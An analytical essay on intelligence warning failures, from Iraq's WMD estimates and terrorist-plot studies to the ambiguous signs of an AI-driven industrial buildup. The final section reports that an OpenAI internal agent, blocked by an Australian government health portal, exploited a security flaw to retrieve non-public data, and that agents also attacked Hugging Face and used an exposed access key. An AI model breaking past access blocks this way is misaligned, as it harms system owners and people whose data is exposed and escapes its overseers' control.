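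On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that supposedly recorded the uranium deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that month that they might be forgeries. CIA officers received the papers from the State Department but kept no copies. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain them for several months, and meanwhile answered officials' questions without mentioning the doubts. In January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraq's search for uranium in Africa. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers, it saw at once that they were false. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

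The British inquiry under Lord Butler nevertheless thought in 2004 that Britain's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa had been reasonable, because the British had relied on other intelligence about the 1999 visit. The CIA had decided in June 2003 that without the forged papers it had too little evidence to say that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had done so, but it did find a 2001 record of Iraqi diplomats apparently turning down an offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman.

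### Why missing evidence did not weaken the theory

Analysts had good reason to think that Iraq could hide a weapons programme. In November 1990 they judged that it probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. They had also estimated that Iraq had up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq admitted in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, that it had made more than 30,000. According to a later account by the National Intelligence Council, analysts in 2002 worried about being surprised again as they had been in 1991.

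They were right to give less weight to unsuccessful searches after this, but some began to treat these failures as evidence for their theory. The WMD Commission quotes a CIA memorandum arguing that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors indicated that the mobile plants were well hidden.

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons. He thinks a round of inspections would find nothing 80 percent of the time if Iraq were hiding weapons, and every time if it had none. One empty round should lower his estimate to about 88 percent, and ten independent empty rounds should lower it to about 49 percent. If the same trick could defeat every search, ten empty rounds would lower his estimate little more than one would. But no number of empty rounds should raise it, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when there are.

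Analysts could reasonably treat Saddam's obstruction of the inspectors as some evidence of hidden weapons, since a government with something to hide is more likely to obstruct. But they also had to allow for other motives.

They also set an almost impossible standard for changing their minds. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but American officers took this for disinformation.

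The chemical weapons estimate rested on several judgments, each built on the one before. Satellite pictures from March 2002 onwards showed ammunition depots with a type of tanker truck that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were there because of chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production within the past year. The agencies stated flatly that production had resumed, but if an analyst thought each inference 80 percent likely given the one before, the probability that all three were right would be only 51 percent.

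Even the increase in trucks may not have been real. In March 2002, American satellites had begun photographing suspect sites much more often, including some depots they had rarely photographed before. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed, so they could not tell whether activity had increased or the satellites were just capturing more of it.

Analysts became more certain of other guesses in the same way. In 1999 they estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 metric tons of chemical agent, largely because its records did not add up. In 2002 they raised the estimate to at least 100 tons. Mistakes about one kind of weapon also led to mistakes about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports persuaded them that a country hiding germ factories was probably hiding chemical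 weapons too.

In August 2003, Tenet defended the estimate as consistent with the agencies' judgments over many years (*Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 2003). Such consistency is weak support for the estimate if analysts start each year from the previous year's conclusion.

### Why Saddam left room for doubt

Saddam wanted to keep his weapons after the 1991 war. He expected the inspections to be brief and easy to evade, but they were so thorough that he had much of his hidden stock destroyed that summer to avoid being caught. His officials kept no proper record of the destruction, so Iraq could not prove it when it later told the truth.

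According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein then needed the United Nations to believe that he had disarmed, so that it would lift the sanctions that were ruining Iraq's economy. But he also wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think that he might still have the weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from Iranian mass attacks in the 1980s and had helped to keep the Americans out of Baghdad in 1991. So he cooperated enough to argue for an end to sanctions without letting inspectors reveal how weak he was. He also meant to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

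Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam Hussein had decided to stop the programmes. When he told his generals in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they were surprised, and many commanders apparently still expected chemical weapons to appear if the army failed. An American spy among those generals would probably have sincerely reported that Iraq had such weapons.

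The WMD Commission therefore blamed the agencies for not producing a single analysis in 12 years that considered whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, rather than for failing to discover the truth. Such an analysis would probably have called the idea unlikely, but it would have given analysts a reason to ask what they would expect to see if it were true. Part of the answer was years of searches that found nothing.

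### Bad analysis or political pressure?

The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, and blamed poor collection and analysis. Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain, although he thought the government's public dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Time's *No Holds Barred* noted that the WMD Commission did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated what the agencies told them.

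The political scientist Robert Jervis also thought that pressure was not the main cause. He argued that, given Saddam's record, the inference that Iraq had active programmes was more plausible than the alternatives, but that analysts were far too certain of it. With better analysis, they would still have judged that Iraq probably had the weapons, but would have acknowledged how little direct evidence there was. He pointed out that the CIA had resisted pressure to find a close link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, and that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had made the same mistake about weapons.

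Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, thought this understated the influence of policy. In his account, the government had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. Analysts knew which conclusions were welcome and could lean towards them without being told to and without noticing. Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argued that leaders have most reason to press their agencies after publicly committing to a disputed policy, because they then need the agencies' authority to win support. This would help explain why the judgments became much firmer in 2002.

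Pressure for war cannot be the whole explanation, because the agencies began raising their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office. But the commission's interviews support Pillar's account more than its conclusion does. The Energy Department's analyst denied any pressure, yet admitted that his department had not wanted to announce before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The intelligence officer for the Middle East said that it would have been very hard to publish the idea that Saddam had disarmed, even as an exercise. CIA analysts said that managers were slow to disown Curveball after the war, partly because of how it would look to the agency's leaders and the administration.

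The analysts told the commission that politics had never altered their judgments. This is good evidence against direct orders, but not against an influence they might not have noticed. The most likely explanation is that Iraq's past led analysts to believe in the weapons, and the approach of war made it harder to say how weak the evidence was.

### Correcting the last mistake

The analysts of 2002 had learned from 1991 that Iraq could hide a large weapons programme. This justified starting from a higher probability and giving less weight to searches that found nothing, but not accepting weak evidence for the weapons while explaining away the evidence against them. Their correction made them less likely to miss a real programme, but left them with no good way to recognize a false alarm.

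Analysts also told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. This was sensible for the troops, because protective suits cost little and a gas attack could cause heavy losses, so even a small chance of an attack meets the warning threshold for issuing them. An invasion costs far more and needs a much higher probability to justify it. But Congress was using the same estimate to decide about the invasion, and nobody had told it that the analysts were assuming the worst. The CIA had handled this better in a paper on Iraq's possible links with al-Qaeda, where it told readers that it was drawing the strongest links the evidence would allow.

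Correcting for a false alarm can do as much harm as correcting for a missed warning. Israel's expensive alert of May 1973 made ministers slower to call up the reserves that October, and the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons made France and Germany slower to believe American warnings in 2022. These few cases don't show that every error leads to its opposite, and some corrections work. The missed warning over Kuwait in 1990 probably helped the United States react quickly when Iraqi troops moved south again in 1994.

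Stricter rules about sources involve the same trade-off. If the agencies had ignored anyone they could not question themselves, Curveball would have done no damage, but they would also have rejected true reports that reached them only through allies. The commission wanted agencies to tell readers how well they had checked each source, rather than use only sources they had fully checked.

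## Whether surprise can be prevented and what has been tried

Inquiries into warning failures usually recommend reforms, as the WMD Commission did after Iraq. Scholars disagree about whether any such reforms could prevent the next surprise.

Betts thinks surprise cannot be prevented. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argues that evidence will always be ambiguous, judgment will always be ambivalent, and reforms will weaken over time. He also thinks many errors come from dilemmas, so correcting one error leads to another. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. In October 1973, people had dismissed fresh signs of war because war was unlikely according to the finished analysis. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

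Betts also pointed out that the United States already had arrangements like the reforms proposed for Israel after the 1973 war, such as a civilian intelligence agency and a research bureau in its foreign ministry, but it had not foreseen the war either.

He puts most of the blame on leaders, who often hear correct warnings and dismiss them. Lack of time is part of the problem. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work. But leaders' mistakes do not explain every surprise. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, a scholarly discussion, notes that General Douglas MacArthur was the main leader at fault when China's intervention in Korea surprised the Americans in 1950, but had less to do with their failure to foresee North Korea's attack that June.

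Reformers think that many failures come from faults that governments can correct. They often cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA learned in early 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member held an American visa, but nobody put him on a watchlist until late August 2001, and he became one of the hijackers. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Spying Blind* that such lapses happened because the CIA and FBI failed to adapt to new threats. The official 9/11 Commission also blamed a lack of imagination. The United States responded by creating the post of Director of National Intelligence and opening a National Counterterrorism Center to combine what the agencies knew.

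Betts warned that such centres reduce competition between analysts and can become large bureaucracies with new barriers to sharing information, according to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*.

### Dahl's foiled plots

Dahl disagrees with both camps. He thinks governments can prevent attacks, but that imagination and reorganization contribute little. In his view, governments need precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it. General strategic warning seldom persuades anyone to act. He said in START's *Dr Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement* that a decision-maker "isn't going to buy it" without solid evidence.

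Most research on surprise starts with attacks that succeeded. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, instead collected 176 unsuccessful attacks and plots against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen were attempted and failed, and the plotters called off nine. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128. He could not establish why the other 24 failed.

Of the 128 plots that outsiders stopped, 89 were inside the United States, and informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped to stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications helped to stop only 17 of the 128. In a typical case from 2006, a shop assistant copying a customer's video to disc saw that it showed men chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles, and he told the police. The FBI placed two informants among the men and watched them for 15 months, then arrested them over a plan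 to attack soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey.

Dahl acknowledges that the list cannot show what separates failed plots from successful ones, because it includes only failed plots. If informants were just as common in successful plots, we could not tell from their presence in 66 failed ones whether they prevent attacks. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) attempted a direct numerical comparison and reported that few researchers had made one.

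Dahl and two colleagues partly corrected this in START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017). They examined plots from 1993 to 2017. Of the 121 plots, 25 had at least some success and 82 percent were wholly or partly foiled, most often through surveillance or an informant. Authorities discovered 61 plots while the plotters were still only communicating their intentions, and 30 only when the attack was under way. Few people acted without any contact with fellow plotters, but 63 percent of those who did, or may have, had some success. This fits Dahl's theory, because an informant can't report a plan that the attacker has told nobody about.

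However, a count of prevented attacks can include false alarms, because some of the foiled plots may never have become attacks. The "Lackawanna Six", a group from near Buffalo who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, were not plotting anything when the FBI arrested them in 2002. In 12 of the plots in the later study, the authorities knew of the plotters' intentions from the start but let them reach the final stage, usually with undercover officers supplying weapons that did not work. Critics question whether such people would have got that far alone.

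### Does this answer Betts?

Surprise is usually easier to prevent in terrorism than in war. The FBI can put an informant among six men planning an attack and arrest them at little risk. A government can rarely place a spy close to a foreign leader, and it cannot stop an army by making arrests. One reviewer of Dahl's book asked what Washington could have done to stop the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 even if it had fully believed the warnings.

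Dahl's book compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned of the Japanese plan and Admiral Chester Nimitz acted on what they told him. It also compares the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993 with a plot to bomb other New York landmarks, which the FBI stopped a few months later. Dahl points out in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* that the second comparison is awkward for reformers, because the same agencies failed and then succeeded without a reorganization in between.

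But in both comparisons the success came soon after a disaster. Pearl Harbor made American commanders more willing to believe their codebreakers. Dahl says the 1993 bombing pushed the police to look for similar groups and officials to listen to what they found. So the comparisons cannot separate the effect of better intelligence from that of a recent shock. Dahl's second condition, a receptive leader, is largely the problem Betts started from. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly takes Dahl to conclude that in conventional attacks, the main difficulty is persuading leaders to accept the intelligence.

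Precise intelligence helps to persuade, as Marwan's message did in 1973. But it did not persuade Stalin in June 1941, and Israeli officers had Hamas's plan for more than a year without believing it.

Dahl also undervalues strategic warning. The FBI found so many plots early because somebody had already decided that jihadist terrorism was worth watching. The Americans did not look hard for the Japanese carriers north of Hawaii in 1941, or for a nuclear test in India in 1998, because they did not expect to find anything.

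Betts is right that some warning failures are inevitable, but individual failures may still have been avoidable, and reforms can still help. A reform that reduced missed attacks from three in ten to two in ten would be well worth having, even though some surprise would remain inevitable.

### Devil's advocates and competing hypotheses

Betts reviewed the remedies people propose most often and thought each was either impractical or a mixed blessing. Several have since had experimental tests.

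Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply received an expert's advice. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted better thinking than any of three kinds of role-player. Colleagues learn little from disagreement they know is required, which may help explain why Israel's devil's advocate unit did not prevent the surprise of 2023.

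Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, gives a more favourable view in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*. He thinks the unit and the rivalry between agencies after 1973 improved Israeli assessments, although he suspects that some of the rivalry was for politicians' attention. He values the practice of proposing far-fetched threats and working out which signs would reveal them.

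Red teams, which imitate an enemy or challenge an assessment from outside, can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet forces. Its members already thought the agency too complacent. They found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one. They also expected it to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. A red team has biases of its own, and readers still have to decide which estimate to believe.

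Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too soon. An analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

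Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 24 people who had to explain an explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. ACH reduced their tendency to favour their first explanation, but only among those with no experience as analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested 50 working analysts, some of whom had just learned ACH. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, using clues whose frequency in each tribe they knew. Those using ACH were better at judging which clues were useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the analysts who used their own methods.

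Two simple calculations helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent.

Both samples were small, and nobody was trying to deceive the participants, so the experiments do not show that ACH is useless in real intelligence work. But they give no reason to rely on its scoring. One weakness is that the label "consistent" ignores how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Field hospitals are consistent with both an attack and an exercise, so a simple count of inconsistencies gives them no weight, even if they are three times as common before attacks as before exercises. Listing the hypotheses is probably more useful than scoring them, since a list made in 2002 would at least have included the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

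### Numbers and forecasters

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. An official who read the estimate could not have known whether the odds were high enough to justify a warning.

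Numbers remove this confusion and preserve information. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match the verbal categories that intelligence agencies use, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. To keep a number from looking more certain than it is, as critics worry it will, an analyst can give a range or explain how weak the evidence is. The analyst should also say exactly what the number refers to, which was unclear in Charles Allen's figure for Iraqi military action in July 1990.

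From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence sponsored a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and border clashes. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. Putting the best 2 percent of forecasters together in teams also improved accuracy. These are among the best-supported remedies for poor forecasting, though not necessarily for surprise attack.

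Professional analysts can also forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from a Canadian government unit that Barnes had headed. In about 94 percent of them, the outcome was the one the analysts had rated more likely. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

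A service with this record could still miss most surprise attacks, because attacks are too rare to affect its average score much. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a service makes 1,000 forecasts and gives a 5 percent chance to each of five attacks that do happen. If its other forecasts average a score of 0.05, its overall score is about 0.054. If it had given all five attacks a 100 percent chance, its overall score would have been about 0.050.

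Correcting for underconfidence could make rare attacks easier to miss. The correction moves probabilities away from 50 percent, towards 0 or 100, for example by squaring the odds. A 10 percent probability of attack, or odds of 1 to 9, would become 1 to 81, or about 1.2 percent. If a government acts only when the probability is at least 2 percent, it would no longer respond. The correction may be right for ordinary events but wrong for an attack whose signs an enemy is hiding.

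Most ordinary forecasts also concern events that nobody is trying to disguise. Forecasters in a tournament answer questions that someone else has written. An analyst in 1941 could have forecast attacks on Manila and Malaya very well without ever being asked about Hawaii.

### Acting on ambiguous warning

If no method can make warning certain, governments have to decide how to act on uncertain warning. Copple thinks American military planners avoid this question by assuming they will receive "unambiguous warning" in time for final preparations. She once watched a group of officers try to define the term for a war plan, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they started.

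Unambiguous warning is also hard to plan around because, in the usual scheme, it comes in the last days before a war. A plan that waits for it requires near-certainty while there is still time to act, which is rare. Copple wants plans to start from ambiguous warning instead, using what an adversary's forces are positioned and ready to do. She is right that a plan should not depend on a signal planners cannot describe. But her main cases are surprises, so they cannot show how often earlier action would have proved unnecessary. She also leaves open which actions ambiguous warning should trigger.

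Wohlstetter advised governments to prepare actions in advance that would be right and feasible while the signals were still ambiguous. Measures that need fewer resources are worth taking on weaker evidence. If a full alert becomes worthwhile at a 2 percent chance of attack, a measure that needs a tenth of the resources and prevents half as much damage becomes worthwhile at 0.4 percent.

The action also has to work against more than one threat. In Hawaii, General Short had prepared several levels of alert and chose the one against sabotage. As part of it, he parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them easily, which also made them easier for Japanese pilots to hit. Keeping ammunition beside the anti-aircraft guns would have helped in an air raid and done little harm otherwise.

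The first objection is cost, since even small measures add up over years of false alarms. Leaders have reason to wait for better evidence before spending money, but they are still making a choice when they wait. In a passage that Moretti quotes, Betts holds leaders at least as responsible as their intelligence services when they decline to pay for defences despite plenty of warning, even if that warning was uncertain.

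Precautions can also provoke a rival. Stalin feared this in 1941, and so did Israel's leaders in 1973. The danger is greatest with steps that would help an attack as well as a defence, such as moving armoured divisions to a border. Filling sandbags, dispersing aircraft to distant airfields or drafting plans is less threatening, though a suspicious rival may still see these as preparations for war. A government can explain a precaution in advance, but the rival has little reason to believe the explanation.

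Finally, alerts become harder to sustain over time. Soldiers get tired, equipment breaks down, and employers want their reservists back. The people who argued for an alert lose influence when no attack follows. After the Israeli alert of May 1973, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. An enemy who knows what triggers an alert can also speed up these effects through conditioning. Rotating units and varying the response can slow them, but responding to every exercise will still strain the defender.

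These objections are weakest for small steps that a government can repeat or keep in place, such as storing tanks in Kuwait, as the United States did before 1994. They are strongest for a general mobilization, so a country that depends on one, as Israel did in 1973, has few cheap ways to respond. It can gain some by keeping a larger regular force at the front, but it then has to pay for that force in quiet years too.

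Some surprises will come from places that no plan covers. Bar therefore wants intelligence services to prepare for recovery as well as warning, by keeping some knowledge of countries that seem unimportant. American naval and military codebreakers had very few Japanese linguists before the war, and only one until 1937, so they had too few translators for the messages they intercepted after Pearl Harbor. Israel recovered quickly against Hamas and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah after October 2023 because it had studied both for years. It knew much less about the Houthis in Yemen and took far longer to respond to them effectively.

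## Why the signs of an AI-driven buildup are ambiguous

The forces that massed on borders in 1941, 1973, 1990 and 2022 were at least recognizable as armies. An AI-driven buildup is a rapid growth in computing, industry or weapons that advanced AI systems largely plan or run. It might begin with data centers, which companies are already building all over the world for ordinary commercial reasons.

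### The industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought, a British research group, use the term "industrial explosion" for industrial growth that keeps speeding up because machines help make more machines. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases of this growth. AI systems direct human workers in the first, machines reproduce themselves without human help in the second, and factories build things with atomic precision in the third. They consider the case for an economy that doubles every week and the natural resources that might limit it. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. They also ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race for the best AI and still win the industrial one. If it could, analysts who compared only AI models might watch the wrong country.

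This is a forecast, and nobody has shown that such an explosion has begun. But there is reason to expect warning, because physical growth takes time and happens in the open. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment are already limiting how fast the data centre industry can grow, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 co-authors warned in 2026 that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months, but even they accept that new supply chains might take longer.

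How much warning this gives depends on the speed of growth. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres, and their estimated capacity grew tenfold in the 24 months to September 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the true capacity would be only about 9 percent above a count made four weeks earlier. If industry doubled every week, its true size would be 16 times a four-week-old count.

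Satellite pictures would therefore be most useful in the first phase, while growth was still fairly slow, but that is also when the signs would look most ordinary. People would still be pouring the concrete and driving the trucks, and a building site looks the same whether a manager or an AI system wrote the schedule.

### The size of the construction boom

The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September that the largest operating AI data centre had a capacity of 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The IEA's 93 sites had reached 17 gigawatts by then. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that they should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete, comparable to Great Britain's demand for power.

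These numbers are enormous, but demand for commercial AI can explain them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a country's construction boom hides an AI-run military buildup. If 95 percent of such buildups would include a new gigawatt data centre, but so would 90 percent of ordinary booms, finding one would raise the chance to only about 5.3 percent.

Outside observers also miss much of the computing. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the roughly 60 sites on Epoch's list in July had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That was about 27 percent of the AI computing deployed worldwide. Only three of the sites were in China, which may have built less, spread its chips over smaller sites, or built large sites that outsiders have not found.

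By 18 November the list in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) had grown to 96 sites, 20 of them still under construction. Some of the increase may reflect better searching rather than new building. Analysts had the same problem when they counted tanker trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002.

Announced plans are even less reliable. In Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have proposed far more data centre capacity than the grids can support, and the IEA does not expect all of it to be built.

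### What the site is for

The same data centre can be used to design medicines and to plan air strikes, whereas a tank is always a weapon, even when it is part of a bluff. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. In this zone, civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a country's economic and military secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but at an AI data centre they might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the owner uses them.

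AI may also make other equipment harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a cargo ship that AI steers without a crew. Its owner could fit it with missile launchers, and it would still look like a merchant ship.

They think governments can choose to make the difference between military and civilian technology clearer. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Governments could similarly keep military AI on separate networks with distinctive hardware. However, a government that wanted to hide a military programme would have good reason to leave it in a commercial building, so the absence of a separate military site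 would be weak evidence that no such programme exists.

### How capable the software is

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. She thinks outsiders could still learn something by tracking energy use and computing power, and they probably could, since a site's electricity use helps set a limit on how much computing it does. But electricity use doesn't show how much work the site gets out of that computing. Suppose two sites each use 100 megawatts, and one has software that needs a tenth of the computing to do the same work. That site can do as much as a one-gigawatt site with the older software.

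The software can also change overnight. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that the leading AI companies are far from able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A country that stole one could make its existing data centres much more capable without any visible physical activity.

### The DeepSeek surprise

Observers faced this problem when DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released two models, V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that its models had cost far less to develop than the leading American ones. Many American AI developers said they were surprised, as did senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) calls the episode a "strategic shock" because American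 policymakers had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

DeepSeek had operated in public view. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, notes that Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, describing its ambition to build human-level AI and even the size of its new office, 1,950 square metres. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

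The technical reports and the chatbot were much better evidence than the other signs, because analysts could use them to judge what DeepSeek's software could do. Many start-ups get flattering profiles and rent large offices, and an analyst could learn from Hangzhou's subsidy which city to watch, but not which company. If 100 Chinese AI companies had similar profiles and two of them went on to rival the American leaders, an analyst relying on a profile alone would have been justified in giving each company only a 2 percent chance of doing so.

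It is less clear that American intelligence failed to give warning. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research, but admits that what they knew is mostly secret. The inference is weak, since Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that leaders can be surprised even after a warning, as Stalin was, because it came too early or did not fit their plans. They also count a surprise as strategic only if it requires a major response, so the label depends partly on how policymakers react. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States set up a new military research agency within months. The Cipher Brief says DeepSeek upset assumptions about the resources needed for advanced AI "briefly, at least".

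Anyone who assumed that Chinese companies could only imitate clearly failed to anticipate DeepSeek. Whether it was also an intelligence failure depends on what the agencies told their leaders in 2024. For those watching for a buildup, the case is mainly evidence against judging capability by the size of data centres, since people were surprised by how much DeepSeek had apparently done with less computing. The case is less helpful on secrecy, because DeepSeek released its models for anyone to try, while a government preparing for war would probably keep its best model to itself.

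### Who or what is in charge

The same data centre could be controlled by a company, a government acting through that company, or an AI system whose decisions people approve without much thought. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know who can authorize spending, which decisions people really check, and what the AI systems do when nobody is checking. That information is mostly in company records.

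AI companies publish some figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes about 80 percent of its code. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. An AI company may want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to avoid regulation, so readers cannot tell whether a figure is more likely to be too high or too low. Even an accurate figure would measure only research, which can speed up without anyone building another factory. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki helped write Hinton and Bengio's paper, which asks governments to require transparent reports on automated AI research.

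Warnings from insiders can be hard to interpret too. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Wang has access to information that the public does not, but according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was implicitly reacting to a public claim from a rival company. A mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved a famous conjecture with Claude's help, though nobody had yet verified the proof. So Wang's statement is not good evidence that Meta had seen something new in its own systems.

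Foreign governments have a reason to spy on AI companies. In October 2026, American prosecutors accused a software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the case showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI or keep up with it (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).

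### The Australian portal

A small incident in 2026 showed how long a sign can stay inside a company. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in parts of the Australian state of Victoria. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards. When a government health statistics website blocked its access to some of the data, the agent found a security flaw and got in anyway. The dates in the table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents the government gave to parliament.

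| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, noticed the email | 84 |
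| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announced it | 97 |

Sources differ slightly on when OpenAI found the intrusion; TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of agent runs and found the intrusion among them. Until then, the company had the evidence but had not recognised it. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also look into why. In Hawaii in 1941, by contrast, the Army and the Navy held their separate pieces of evidence on the same island.

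Australian officials still relied partly on OpenAI to learn what else its agents had done. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said contacts with three other public websites, including the Victorian health department's, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to a fuller account from OpenAI, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, agents had also found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information.

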